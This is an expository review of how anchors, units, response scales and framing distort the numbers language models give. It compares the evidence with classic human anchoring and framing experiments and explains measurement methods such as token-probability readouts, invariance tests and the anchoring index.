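# How units, anchors and framing change the numbers language models give

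## How a number is obtained from a language model, and what counts as a distortion

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and continue the text they are given. People ask them for numbers, such as the probability that a clinical trial will succeed, the hours a programming job will take, or the probability that the answer the model just gave is correct. These numbers can depend on details of the question that are irrelevant to the answer. A model may give a higher estimate after the question mentions a large unrelated number, or a different probability when the same facts are described as failures instead of successes. Psychologists documented both effects in people decades ago and named them anchoring and framing. Researchers also find that a language model's numbers can shift when only the unit or the range of permitted answers changes.

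Elicitation is the procedure for getting a number from a respondent. It includes the question and its context, the unit, the response scale (the set of answers the question allows) and how the asker reads the reply. Any of these can distort the number, and knowing how the number is produced helps to tell when one has.

### How a model writes a number

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The model takes the tokens so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, write the probability of a whole string as the product of these steps, where the vertical bar means "given":

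p(w₁ w₂ w₃ …) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × …

Language models also split numbers into tokens, and the split differs between model families. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a single token for each number of up to three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the number 100 is one token in Llama 3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, which add a token for a leading space.

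A model that writes a number digit by digit writes the leading digit first. A "2" may become 2, 23 or 2,300, and Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* that the steps that fix the order of magnitude, such as placing the decimal point or ending the number, often come late. But much of the estimate already exists before the model writes the first digit. Piskorz and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue series of numbers and trained a small classifier on the model's internal state just before it began to write. The classifier identified the next number's order of magnitude with more than 90% accuracy.

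### Three ways to read the answer

The simplest way to obtain a number from a language model is to read the one it writes. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, described a keen birdwatcher to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and asked how likely it was that the man drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The instructions specified the format of the last line, and the model ended with "Probability: 2%". When a model writes a number to express how sure it is, researchers call that number verbalized confidence.

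The numbers language models write are coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify a standard set of short texts and give its confidence in each answer. It gave eight different confidence values in total, and more than half the time the value was exactly 95%. A small influence on such a model can easily leave the written number unchanged, or make it jump from one common value to the next.

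Token probabilities give a finer reading, because they show the answers the model might have written and did not. Where a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, rebuild the probability of a two-digit answer by multiplication: P("23") = P("2") × P("3" given "2"). They count a lone "2" as the answer 2 only if the next token ends the reply; otherwise 2 would absorb probability that belongs to 20 or 23. The model's whole distribution can then serve as the answer, or the researcher can reduce it to an average. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for confidence between 0 and 1. The reply starts with "0.", the method reads the probability P(d) of each digit d that could follow, and the midpoint of each tenth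 stands for that tenth:

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the digits 9, 8 and 7 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.90. Swapping the probabilities of 9 and 8 would lower it to 0.87. If the confidence were read only from the most likely digit, the same swap would lower it by a full tenth.

The remaining readout is the spread of answers over repeated samples. The researcher asks the same question many times, and the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Piskorz and colleagues drew 100 answers per question, took the median as the central estimate and measured spread by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that, with enough draws, the share of each answer should approach its token probability. The same paper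 warns that the first token of a reply may belong to a preliminary comment and not to the answer.

These readouts measure different things. Wagner and Abend explain why with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that has to predict the next toss does best by always predicting heads, so the token "heads" should have a probability near 1. A model that has to report the chance of heads should write 60%. Both are right, although they differ by about 40 percentage points (pp, the difference between two percentages). Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five models had already given and measured the probability of the same words after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of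 their 20 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of prompt reversed whether the token probability or the written confidence looked better.

Most studies of anchors, scales and framing use the number the model writes, often over several repeats, partly because that is the number a user sees. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* gives this reason for using verbalized confidence, and adds that many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. Token probabilities have become harder to get from models that reason at length before they reply. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) could read them from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but had to sample GPT-5 repeatedly. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Developers cannot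 turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so only written numbers and repeated samples are available for these two models. Studies that do read token probabilities, such as *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), tend to use smaller models whose parameters anyone can download.

### The parts of a numeric question

A question that asks for a number has six parts that the asker can change separately. The table uses a software repair as an example. Its last column shows how a careful respondent's answer would change with each part, after all answers are converted to the same unit.

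| Part | One version | Another version | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Time the repair takes | Chance of finishing within a day | Yes, it is another question |
| Unit | Hours | Minutes | No |
| Example figures | "for example, 2 hours" | "for example, 20 hours" | Only if the figure is evidence |
| Response scale | 0 to 10 hours | 0 to 100 hours | Only if the range is evidence |
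| Description of the facts | "9 of 10 tests pass" | "1 of 10 tests fails" | No |
| Referent | The model itself | A skilled programmer | Usually |

The referent is the person or system whose performance the question asks about. A model and a programmer may well need different amounts of time for a task, so different estimates for them don't indicate a distortion. But the referent should make no difference when the question is whether a given answer is correct, because that doesn't depend on who gave it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) places each option of a multiple-choice question in turn either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, then asks how likely "your answer" or "the answer" is to be correct.

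### The invariance test

Invariance is the requirement that equivalent questions get the same answer once the answers are in a common unit. To test it, a researcher writes several versions of a question that differ in only one part, asks the model each one separately, converts the answers and compares them. If the model answers "90 minutes" to one version, it passes if it answers "1.5 hours" to another, but fails if it answers "3 hours".

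Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, applied this test to 3,600 arithmetic problems with exact answers. The problems expressed the same quantities in different forms, such as 3/4 litre and 0.75 litre, or 2 metres and 200 centimetres. A program converted the replies using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Misreading a reply can also produce a false alarm. The program did not recognise numbers such as 8.23 × 10³, so it marked many correct answers as failures until Atta-Duncan extended its rules.

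Answers on different response scales also need to be converted to a common scale before they are compared. Jhang converts an answer y on a scale from 0 to M into a percentage with 100 × y/M, so a 3 on a scale from 0 to 7 becomes 42.9%. If a question permits only whole numbers, neighbouring answers on that scale are 14.3 percentage points apart, and rounding alone can move an estimate by up to 7.1 points. A gap smaller than that between a 0–7 answer and a 0–100 answer is not evidence of distortion.

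The order of operations also matters when a conversion involves division. Suppose a model estimates 30 minutes per task in one sample and 60 in another. Averaging first gives 45 minutes per task, or 1.33 tasks an hour. Converting first gives 2 and 1 tasks an hour, which average 1.5. The difference comes from the order of averaging and converting, not from an inconsistency in the model.

### The anchoring index and framing asymmetry

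An anchor is a number shown before or within a question that may pull the estimate towards itself. The anchoring index expresses the pull as a share of the distance between a high and a low anchor:

raw index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means no pull and 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For quantities such as populations or prices, where errors tend to be multiples, Jhang uses logarithms:

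log index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Jhang sets the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5, so a true value of 120 gives anchors of 180 and 80. Suppose the model estimates 130 after the high anchor and 110 after the low one. The raw index is 20/100 = 0.20. The log index is ln(130/110) / ln(180/80) = 0.167/0.811, or about 0.21. The two forms nearly agree here because the anchors are close together. With anchors of 1,200 and 12 and estimates of 240 and 60, the raw index is 0.15 and the log index is 0.30. Comparisons between studies therefore have to use the same form.

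Neither form shows how much of the difference came from each anchor, so Jhang also asks every question without an anchor. If the model's estimate without an anchor is 128, the low anchor moved it by 18 and the high anchor by 2.

A framing effect is a change in the answer when the same facts appear in logically equivalent words. Jhang measures it as framing asymmetry, the absolute difference between the answers y under the two descriptions:

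framing asymmetry = |y(positive) − y(negative)|

In Jhang's test, 60% of cases belong to group A and 40% to group B. One version of the question gives each group's success rate and the other gives its failure rate, but both ask for the overall probability of success. If the success rates are 35% and 55%, the answer is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 55 = 43%. The equivalent failure rates, 65% and 45%, give the same answer. A model that answers 43% to one version and 49% to the other has an asymmetry of 6 percentage points. The whole difference is error, because the figures in the question fully determine the answer and the wording adds no evidence.

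### When a changed answer is reasonable

Most real questions are less clear-cut, and a respondent may rightly learn from their wording. An irrelevant anchor, such as the output of a random-number generator, carries no information, so any movement towards it is a mistake. An informative anchor is a number presented as evidence, and a simple statistical rule gives how far it should move an estimate. If the respondent's own estimate has an error variance of v and the anchor, from an independent source, has an error variance of u, the anchor should get a weight of v/(u + v). When the two are equally reliable, the weight is one half, so a respondent who follows the rule has a raw anchoring index of 0.5 without any bias. If the respondent already knows the answer, v is close to zero, and the index should be too.

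Jhang therefore presents the same numbers in two ways, once as random output and once as the figure from a "reliable reference source", and subtracts the index for the random number from the index for the reference. A large positive difference means that the model distinguishes evidence from noise, but not that its estimates are better. Jhang's reference figures are all wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that relies on them gives less accurate estimates than one that ignores them.

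The scale offered with a question can also be evidence about the answer. If someone asks how long a repair will take and offers answers from "under 10 minutes" to "over 2 hours", they presumably have a small repair in mind, while options from one day to several weeks suggest a large one. Using this hint is sensible when the question says little else about the repair. The case for calling a shift a distortion is strongest when the question states that the range is arbitrary or supplies everything needed to work out the answer.

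### Bias, noise and accuracy

A model may also give different answers to the same question. This random variation is called noise. Bias is a shift in the centre of the answers that averaging more samples does not remove. Setting the software to always take the most probable token reduces noise but does not always remove it. When Atta-Duncan repeated ten prompts with this setting, the model Mistral Small 4 changed one answer from 33.79 to 33.7925.

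Ordinary random variation between answers can look like an anchoring effect. If repeated answers to one question have a standard deviation of 15, the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21. The gap of 20 between the earlier estimates of 130 and 110 is therefore weak evidence of anchoring. With 100 answers after each anchor, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 2, and the same gap is far too large to attribute to noise.

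Framing asymmetry needs more care because it is an absolute difference, which is never negative, so chance gaps do not cancel out. If single answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 pp, two answers to the identical question will differ by 5.6 pp on average. An asymmetry of 6 pp between single answers is therefore close to what noise alone would produce. Researchers can account for this by measuring how much the model's answers differ when the same question is repeated, or by keeping the sign of each difference and checking whether one description gives higher answers across many questions.

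Consistency is different from accuracy. In Atta-Duncan's problems, the models answered the standard wording correctly in 96.9% to 99.6% of cases, but gave the same answer to all versions of a problem in only 85.1% to 98.1%. A test with one wording would therefore have missed most of the failures. Models gave the same wrong answer to every version on at most 0.3% of problems. That rate applies to easy arithmetic, where the calculation pulls every version towards the right value. Forecasts and self-assessments have no such calculation, and a model can report 95% confidence in every format while only 70% of its answers are correct. Such a model passes the invariance test but is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often its answers are correct.

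Estimates can also be accurate on average even though anchors have moved them. The anchored estimates of 130 and 110, for example, average 120, the true value. A change that removes one sign of distortion may also make the estimates less accurate. When Jhang used smaller response scales, the models' answers matched a percentage from the question much less often, but their average error increased.

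## How the same changes move people's estimates

Psychologists have studied these shifts in people for more than fifty years, and their experiments show how much distortion to expect from an ordinary respondent. They have also proposed four competing explanations, which make different predictions about when an estimate will move.

### Anchors

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than this number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65, a raw anchoring index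 of 20/55, or 0.36. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, and the product of those numbers is larger in the descending order.

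Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) compared anchoring across questions about miles, people and years. They first had a calibration group estimate each quantity without an anchor, then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of these estimates and the high anchor at the 85th, so that both were about equally extreme for every question. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles. They could then express each anchored estimate as a percentile of the calibration group's estimates and pool the results. *What have I just done?* reports that anchors also shift people's accounts of their own recent behaviour.

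Large studies have replicated these anchoring effects. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples, using four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions to test anchoring. The effect sizes, measured with Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations), were 1.17 for the distance from San Francisco to New York, 1.79 for the population of Chicago, 2.23 for the height of Mount Everest and 2.42 for daily births in the United States. All four effects were statistically significant in every sample. The original study's average was 0.93, but that figure was calculated from correlations across 15 questions in a study with a different design, so the larger effects in the replication do not show that anchoring has grown.

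The strength of anchoring varied between samples more than chance would explain. Klein and colleagues suggest that some groups knew more about the height of Everest or the population of Chicago, and people who know the answer have little reason to shift their estimates toward the anchor. Most of the samples came from rich Western countries.

### Response ranges

In *Response scales* (1985), Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and a colleague asked people how much television they watched each day. For some respondents, the lowest option was half an hour or less and the highest was anything over two and a half hours. For the others, the lowest option already covered everything below two and a half hours, and the highest began at four and a half. Both scales had a boundary at two and a half hours, so the researchers could compare the share of each group that reported watching more than that.

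People given the low scale were less likely to report watching television for more than two and a half hours, and they guessed that the average person watched less. Two hours looks like heavy viewing on a scale that ends at two and a half, and the scale also affected later answers. In the first experiment, with 132 adults, people who had used the low scale rated television as more important in their lives. In the second, with 79 employees, they were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure activities.

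Klein and colleagues found a d of 0.49, almost identical to the original 0.50. The effect was significant in 24 of the 36 samples and never significant in the opposite direction. Unlike anchoring, it varied little across samples.

The numbers printed on a rating scale can change people's answers even when the labels and number of options stay the same. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, in *Rating Scales* (1991), asked a representative sample of German adults how successful they had been in life. Both versions of the scale had eleven points, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose 5 or lower. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent values of 0 or lower. People may have read "not at all successful" as an absence of success when it was numbered 0, but as failure when it was numbered −5.

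### Units

Units change people's uncertainty as well as their estimates. Zimmerman (2022), in *Essays on the Uncertainty of Continuous Outcomes*, describes experiments conducted with Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio and later published in *Cognition*. Participants gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

In one experiment, people estimated how many eggs a grocery store would sell on a Saturday. Those who answered in single eggs typically gave intervals 263 eggs wide, while those who answered in dozens gave intervals equivalent to 650 eggs. If participants had ignored the unit completely, the second interval would have been 12 times as wide as the first, but it was only 2.5 times as wide. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 0.37 of the full error (ln(2.5)/ln(12)), so people made most of the conversion. Zimmerman attributes the remaining error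 to people giving numbers that are all too high in the larger unit, which also widens the interval between them. The effect was fairly large (d = 0.71), although the exclusion rules removed 66 of the 305 participants. UCLA Anderson Review's *Change a Unit of Measurement and Watch People Magnify Uncertainties* describes a similar result from the published paper, in which 587 people estimated sales of seltzer in cans, 8-packs or 24-packs. The error grew with pack size.

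Zimmerman also tested two quantities that differ by a fixed amount. A carnival fortune teller paid $1,500 a week for a booth, so weekly profit was always revenue minus $1,500, and the uncertainty about both should have been the same. People's intervals averaged $1,123 wide for revenue and $901 for profit. This evidence is weaker, because the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

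The third kind of change inverts the unit, for example from dollars per gallon to gallons per $40. Suppose a driver expects petrol to cost $3 a gallon, with a symmetric interval from $2 to $4. For $40, the driver would get 13.3 gallons at $3, 20 at $2 and 10 at $4. The interval now extends 6.7 gallons above the centre but only 3.3 below it, so a person cannot consistently hold symmetric beliefs in both units. Yet people tend to give roughly symmetric intervals in whichever unit the question uses. In *When Metrics Matter*, Zimmerman, Spiller and colleagues (2021) converted all their participants' answers to dollars per gallon. The upper part of the interval was 1.36 times as long as the lower part for people who had answered in that unit, and 2.2 times as long for those who had answered in gallons per $40. Experiments with pay rates and exchange rates gave similar results. However, in two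 of these three experiments the width of the intervals also changed, which the researchers had not predicted and their theory does not explain.

People's estimates also depend on whether they are given a probability and asked for a value, or given a value and asked for a probability. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, by giving values that had a 10% or 90% chance of exceeding the truth. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that each exceeded the truth. If the groups had agreed, the odds would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident: events it had given a 10% probability happened 24% of the time. The second was too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. Anyone surveying people about extinction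 risk must also choose whether to ask for a date or a probability.

### Stopping the adjustment too soon

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate, but not far enough. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, attribute this to people stopping at the first value they find plausible. Suppose someone thinks the Mississippi could be anywhere from 800 to 3,000 miles long. They would stop near 800 if they started from 70, and near 3,000 if they started from 5,000.

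If adjustment takes time and effort, anchors should affect people more when they are hurried or distracted, and less when they try harder. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction about time in four experiments with 898 people, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. In one, 368 people answered general knowledge questions. A time limit cut their average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds but did not strengthen the anchoring effect. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Two replications of Epley and Gilovich's work also found no evidence that warning people about anchors reduces anchoring, and one found no effect of mental load.

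Some evidence still favours adjustment. People can report the steps they take away from an anchor, although in some of these studies they were told to move in one direction. Röseler and colleagues reject the current model but still consider adjustment the most promising idea, as long as people can also move back towards the anchor. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes a variant that does not depend on effort, in which people avoid values far from the anchor because the anchor makes those values feel extreme.

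Röseler and colleagues also found that the anchoring effect depended on how people gave their answers. It was large when they typed a number into an empty field, mixed when they marked a position on a visual scale, and absent when they chose between two numbers. The last result comes from only 60 people, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

### Recalling facts that fit the anchor

Strack and Mussweiler argue that an anchor affects people's estimates by changing which facts they recall. On their account, people asked whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles consider the possibility that it is about that long and recall facts that fit, such as the number of states it crosses. Those facts still come to mind easily when they make their own estimate. The anchor should therefore have no effect if people would have recalled the same facts without it.

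Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found support for the second prediction. In earlier experiments that supported the first, people recognised words for expensive cars faster after considering a high price for a car. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, found no support for the theory in four experiments using an established test or in a fifth using another method. Bahník later reported that anchors do not bring to mind examples associated with their value. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as refuted. People may still recall facts selectively on some questions, but the theory no longer looks like a general explanation of anchoring.

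### Using the scale differently

Frederick and Mochon proposed that an anchor can change the number people give without changing what they believe. *Anchoring without scale distortion* illustrates the idea with the Eiffel Tower. After people have considered 800 metres, 300 metres seems small, so they give a larger number for the tower even though they picture it just as before.

On this account, an anchor should affect only answers on its own scale. Frederick and Mochon found that estimating a wolf's weight influenced a later estimate of a giraffe's weight only if both used the same unit. The theory also explains why the effect can occur without a comparison question. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019) confirmed in *Variations on anchoring* that an estimate shifts the next one toward it when both are on the same scale.

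The main evidence against the theory is an experiment in *Anchoring without scale distortion* that used thirteen random anchors on a single scale. If the theory were right, high and low anchors would have stretched the scale in opposite directions and largely cancelled out, but estimates still moved towards the anchor given with each question. Changes in how people use the scale may contribute to anchoring, but they cannot be the only cause. How much they contribute matters in practice, because an anchor that changes the number a person writes down but not their belief should not change their decision.

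### Taking the question as a hint

People may also treat the numbers in a question as information from the person asking it. Schwarz (1991) argues that respondents take the middle of a response scale to be typical behaviour and the ends to be the extremes. The television study fits this account well, because the range changed people's guesses about the average viewer as well as their reports about themselves. If people do treat numbers this way, an anchor should affect their estimates more when it seems to come from someone who knows the subject, and an obviously random number should have no effect.

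The wheel of fortune result contradicts the second part of this prediction, since participants watched the wheel spin. But the instructions also told them to estimate by moving up or down from the number on the wheel, which some may have taken as advice to stay near it. Anchoring also affects how much people say they would pay for something. Earlier studies had disagreed about this effect, and *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* found it generally robust across procedures and groups of participants.

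Many other experiments use relevant anchors. Röseler and colleagues presented anchors as truthful hints about the lengths of rivers in one experiment and as another participant's answer in a second. Some movement towards such numbers is reasonable, so the size of these effects does not measure bias alone. The egg effect may also be partly reasonable, because people asked about dozens may infer that the store sells a lot of eggs. This explanation fits the fortune teller example less well, because participants knew the fortune teller's prices, hours and costs.

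### What could carry over to a language model

The inference account is the easiest to apply to language models, because it doesn't depend on human memory or effort. People usually mention a number or offer a range for a reason, and a model trained to predict their text can learn this pattern. Its estimates should then move further towards a figure from a reference source than towards a random one. Jhang makes this comparison.

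Scale distortion could also occur in language models, as long as a model's internal estimate is separate from the number it writes. To test this, a researcher could give an anchor in metres and ask for the answer in feet, or have the model choose the taller of two towers. If the anchor shifts only answers in metres, it has changed how the model uses the scale rather than its estimate.

Strack and Mussweiler's account of selective recall assumes that people more easily remember facts they have recently used. A language model has a rough counterpart to this, because it computes every token after the anchor from text that includes the anchor. A high anchor could make the model more likely to write facts about large quantities in its reasoning. A researcher could check this by comparing the facts it writes after high and low anchors.

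Insufficient adjustment is the hardest explanation to apply to a model that answers immediately. Such a model does not get tired or hurry, and Piskorz and colleagues could usually read the order of magnitude of its answer from its internal state before it wrote a digit. But a model that reasons in writing can start from the anchor and stop at the first plausible value, as people are thought to do.

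Models' training data may also include descriptions of these experiments. A model that recognises the wheel-of-fortune experiment can give the correct percentage and still shift its estimate towards an anchor in a question it has never seen.

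## Anchors: how a number in the prompt pulls the estimate

Researchers can run the same anchoring trials on language models as on people, and can repeat each trial hundreds of times because a model starts every new conversation with no memory of the last. The results differ widely between models. A random number shifts some models' estimates almost as far as it could and has no effect on others. Some models' prior knowledge of the answer explains only part of this variation.

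### One trial from start to finish

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on SynAnchors, their set of 100 anchoring questions. In a typical trial, the model first reads instructions to answer briefly, keep to the units in the question and never refuse. It then has to say in one word whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500. After it replies, the researchers ask how many fjords there are, without repeating the 2,500, and the model has to answer with a number.

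By then the conversation contains the question twice, the anchor, and the model's own "Higher" or "Lower". All of this text can affect the estimate, even though the final question doesn't mention the anchor.

Huang and colleagues ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They discarded the top and bottom 15% of the answers in each group, took the median of the rest and calculated a raw anchoring index.

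Sixty of the questions follow this pattern. The other forty use a number that is clearly unrelated to the answer. For example, the prompt mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114, then asks for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. These prompts have no comparison question, and the researchers compare the model's estimates with those it gives without the unrelated number.

### How far the estimates move

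Huang and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-R1 to draft the questions. Human reviewers kept those with a verifiable answer that common models were unlikely to know. A comparison question counted as anchored if the estimates after the high and low anchors differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. A slot-machine question counted if the estimates changed significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table shows eight of the eleven models.

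| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
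| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Huang and colleagues put the usual anchoring index for people at 0.4 to 0.6. The smaller models are in or near that range, and the larger ones are somewhat below it. Most models followed the slot machine's number less often than they followed the comparison figure.

These averages probably overstate the pull. The researchers took the absolute value of each index, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor counts the same as one that moved towards it, and chance differences don't cancel out. The slot-machine measure has the same problem. GPT-4o's answers to those questions changed by 11.4% on average, which is about how much repeated answers with a standard deviation of 10% would differ without any anchor. The significance test filters much of this noise out of the count of anchored questions, but it doesn't check that the estimate moved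 towards the slot machine's number.

Jhang kept the sign of the index and tested newer models on 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The anchors were random numbers equal to the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5, each with a higher-or-lower question. Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model that Jhang ran with reasoning turned off, had an average log index of 0.946. Since the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, this means the estimate after the high anchor was typically about 2.15 times the estimate after the low one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039, or a difference of only about 3%.

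The indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. For Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b, Jhang tested whether the pull was greater than zero and found no significant effect, although 50 questions can't rule out a weak one. Jhang reports the results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only descriptively, without this test, because both models answered too many questions correctly in a pilot.

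Qwen3-8B's index is about twice the SynAnchors study's index for Qwen2.5-7B, but the two are hard to compare because one is logarithmic and the other raw, and the models belong to different generations. Jhang's anchors are also close to the truth. When a model is unsure of the answer, either anchor may be plausible enough for it to repeat exactly, which is less likely with an absurdly large number.

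### Do stronger models resist better?

In the SynAnchors results, anchors shifted the estimates of larger models less than those of small ones, and shifted those of the two reasoning models least. But an earlier paper, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024), compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and concluded that hints containing a high or low figure consistently biased the stronger models.

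Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies define anchoring. Lou and Sun looked for answers that were significantly higher after the high hint than after the low one. A model that answers consistently can meet this criterion with a tiny shift, so "consistently biased" doesn't necessarily mean the bias is large. On one of their questions, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time without a hint, so almost any change would have been noticeable. A weaker model with scattered answers could shift further and still not reach significance.

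The studies also used different kinds of anchors. According to Huang and colleagues, Lou and Sun's hints were facts and expert opinions. A capable model has some reason to use an expert's figure, so a stronger model might rightly move its estimate more after an expert's opinion and less after a number from a slot machine. Jhang notes that AnchorBench, a set of tests that Borjigin and colleagues published in 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and Jhang's own experiment does the same.

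The evidence that reasoning itself reduces anchoring is weak. Across all the SynAnchors questions, Qwen3-235B was anchored on 22%, DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, and GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it replies, on 27.3%. The largest gap is about five percentage points, which chance could easily produce. The models also differ in size, training data and developer, so running one model with reasoning on and off would be a much better test.

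Huang and colleagues also examined what DeepSeek-R1 wrote while reasoning. The model mentioned the anchor less often on questions where its estimate had not shifted. They suggest that other information dilutes the anchor as the model reasons. But the model may not need to discuss the 2,500 if it can already work out the number of fjords from what it knows.

### What the model already believes

If knowledge explains resistance, the same model should ignore anchors on familiar facts and follow them on unfamiliar ones. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on both. On well-known general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly zero. On questions about invented quantities, whose values the model could not have learned, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially repeated the anchor. The paper gives a human figure of about 0.49.

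The same model's estimates barely moved in Jhang's experiment, so its low index there does not show that it resists anchors in general. The paper also varied whether the prompt named the anchoring experiment. Naming it slightly increased the effect on the invented quantities.

Repeating the anchor may have been sensible in this case. If a question about an invented quantity contains only one number, that number is the only evidence available, as the paper points out. This reasoning holds if the number may have come from someone who knows the quantity, but not if it came from a slot machine, because its output gives no information about the quantity.

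Most questions people need estimates for lie between these extremes. Nobody can look up the result of next year's election or how long a new software project will take, but a model can know a lot that is relevant to either. People in anchoring experiments usually have this kind of partial knowledge. Tests on the height of Everest or on made-up quantities are therefore weak evidence of how far an anchor would move a forecast.

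Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, measured how certain a model was of its answer and how much an anchor changed it. They took 50 questions from human anchoring studies and gave each one nine possible answers. One question asked how old Gandhi was when he died, with answers from 64 to 79. They calculated the probability a model assigned to each answer, first without an anchor and then with one. For the Gandhi question, the anchor was a statement that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79. They measured certainty as the highest probability the model gave any answer without an anchor. They measured the anchor's effect as the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. If an anchor takes 10 percentage points from the answer 78 and gives them to 79, the distance is 0.10.

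Models that were more certain moved less. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a decrease of about 0.04 in the distance moved. Once Owusu and Feldman controlled for certainty, the size of the model's original error made no significant difference. A model that was certain of a wrong answer moved as little as one that was equally certain of a right answer, so knowledge protects a model from anchors only to the extent that it makes the model certain.

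The arithmetic of probabilities may be enough to explain this pattern. When a language model converts its internal scores into probabilities, adding a fixed amount to one answer's score multiplies that answer's odds by a fixed factor. Suppose an anchor triples the odds of the answer it suggests. If the model gave that answer a probability of 50%, the probability rises to 75%, a shift of 25 points. If the model was nearly sure of another answer and gave this one 5%, the probability rises to 13.6%, a shift of 8.6 points, or about a third as much.

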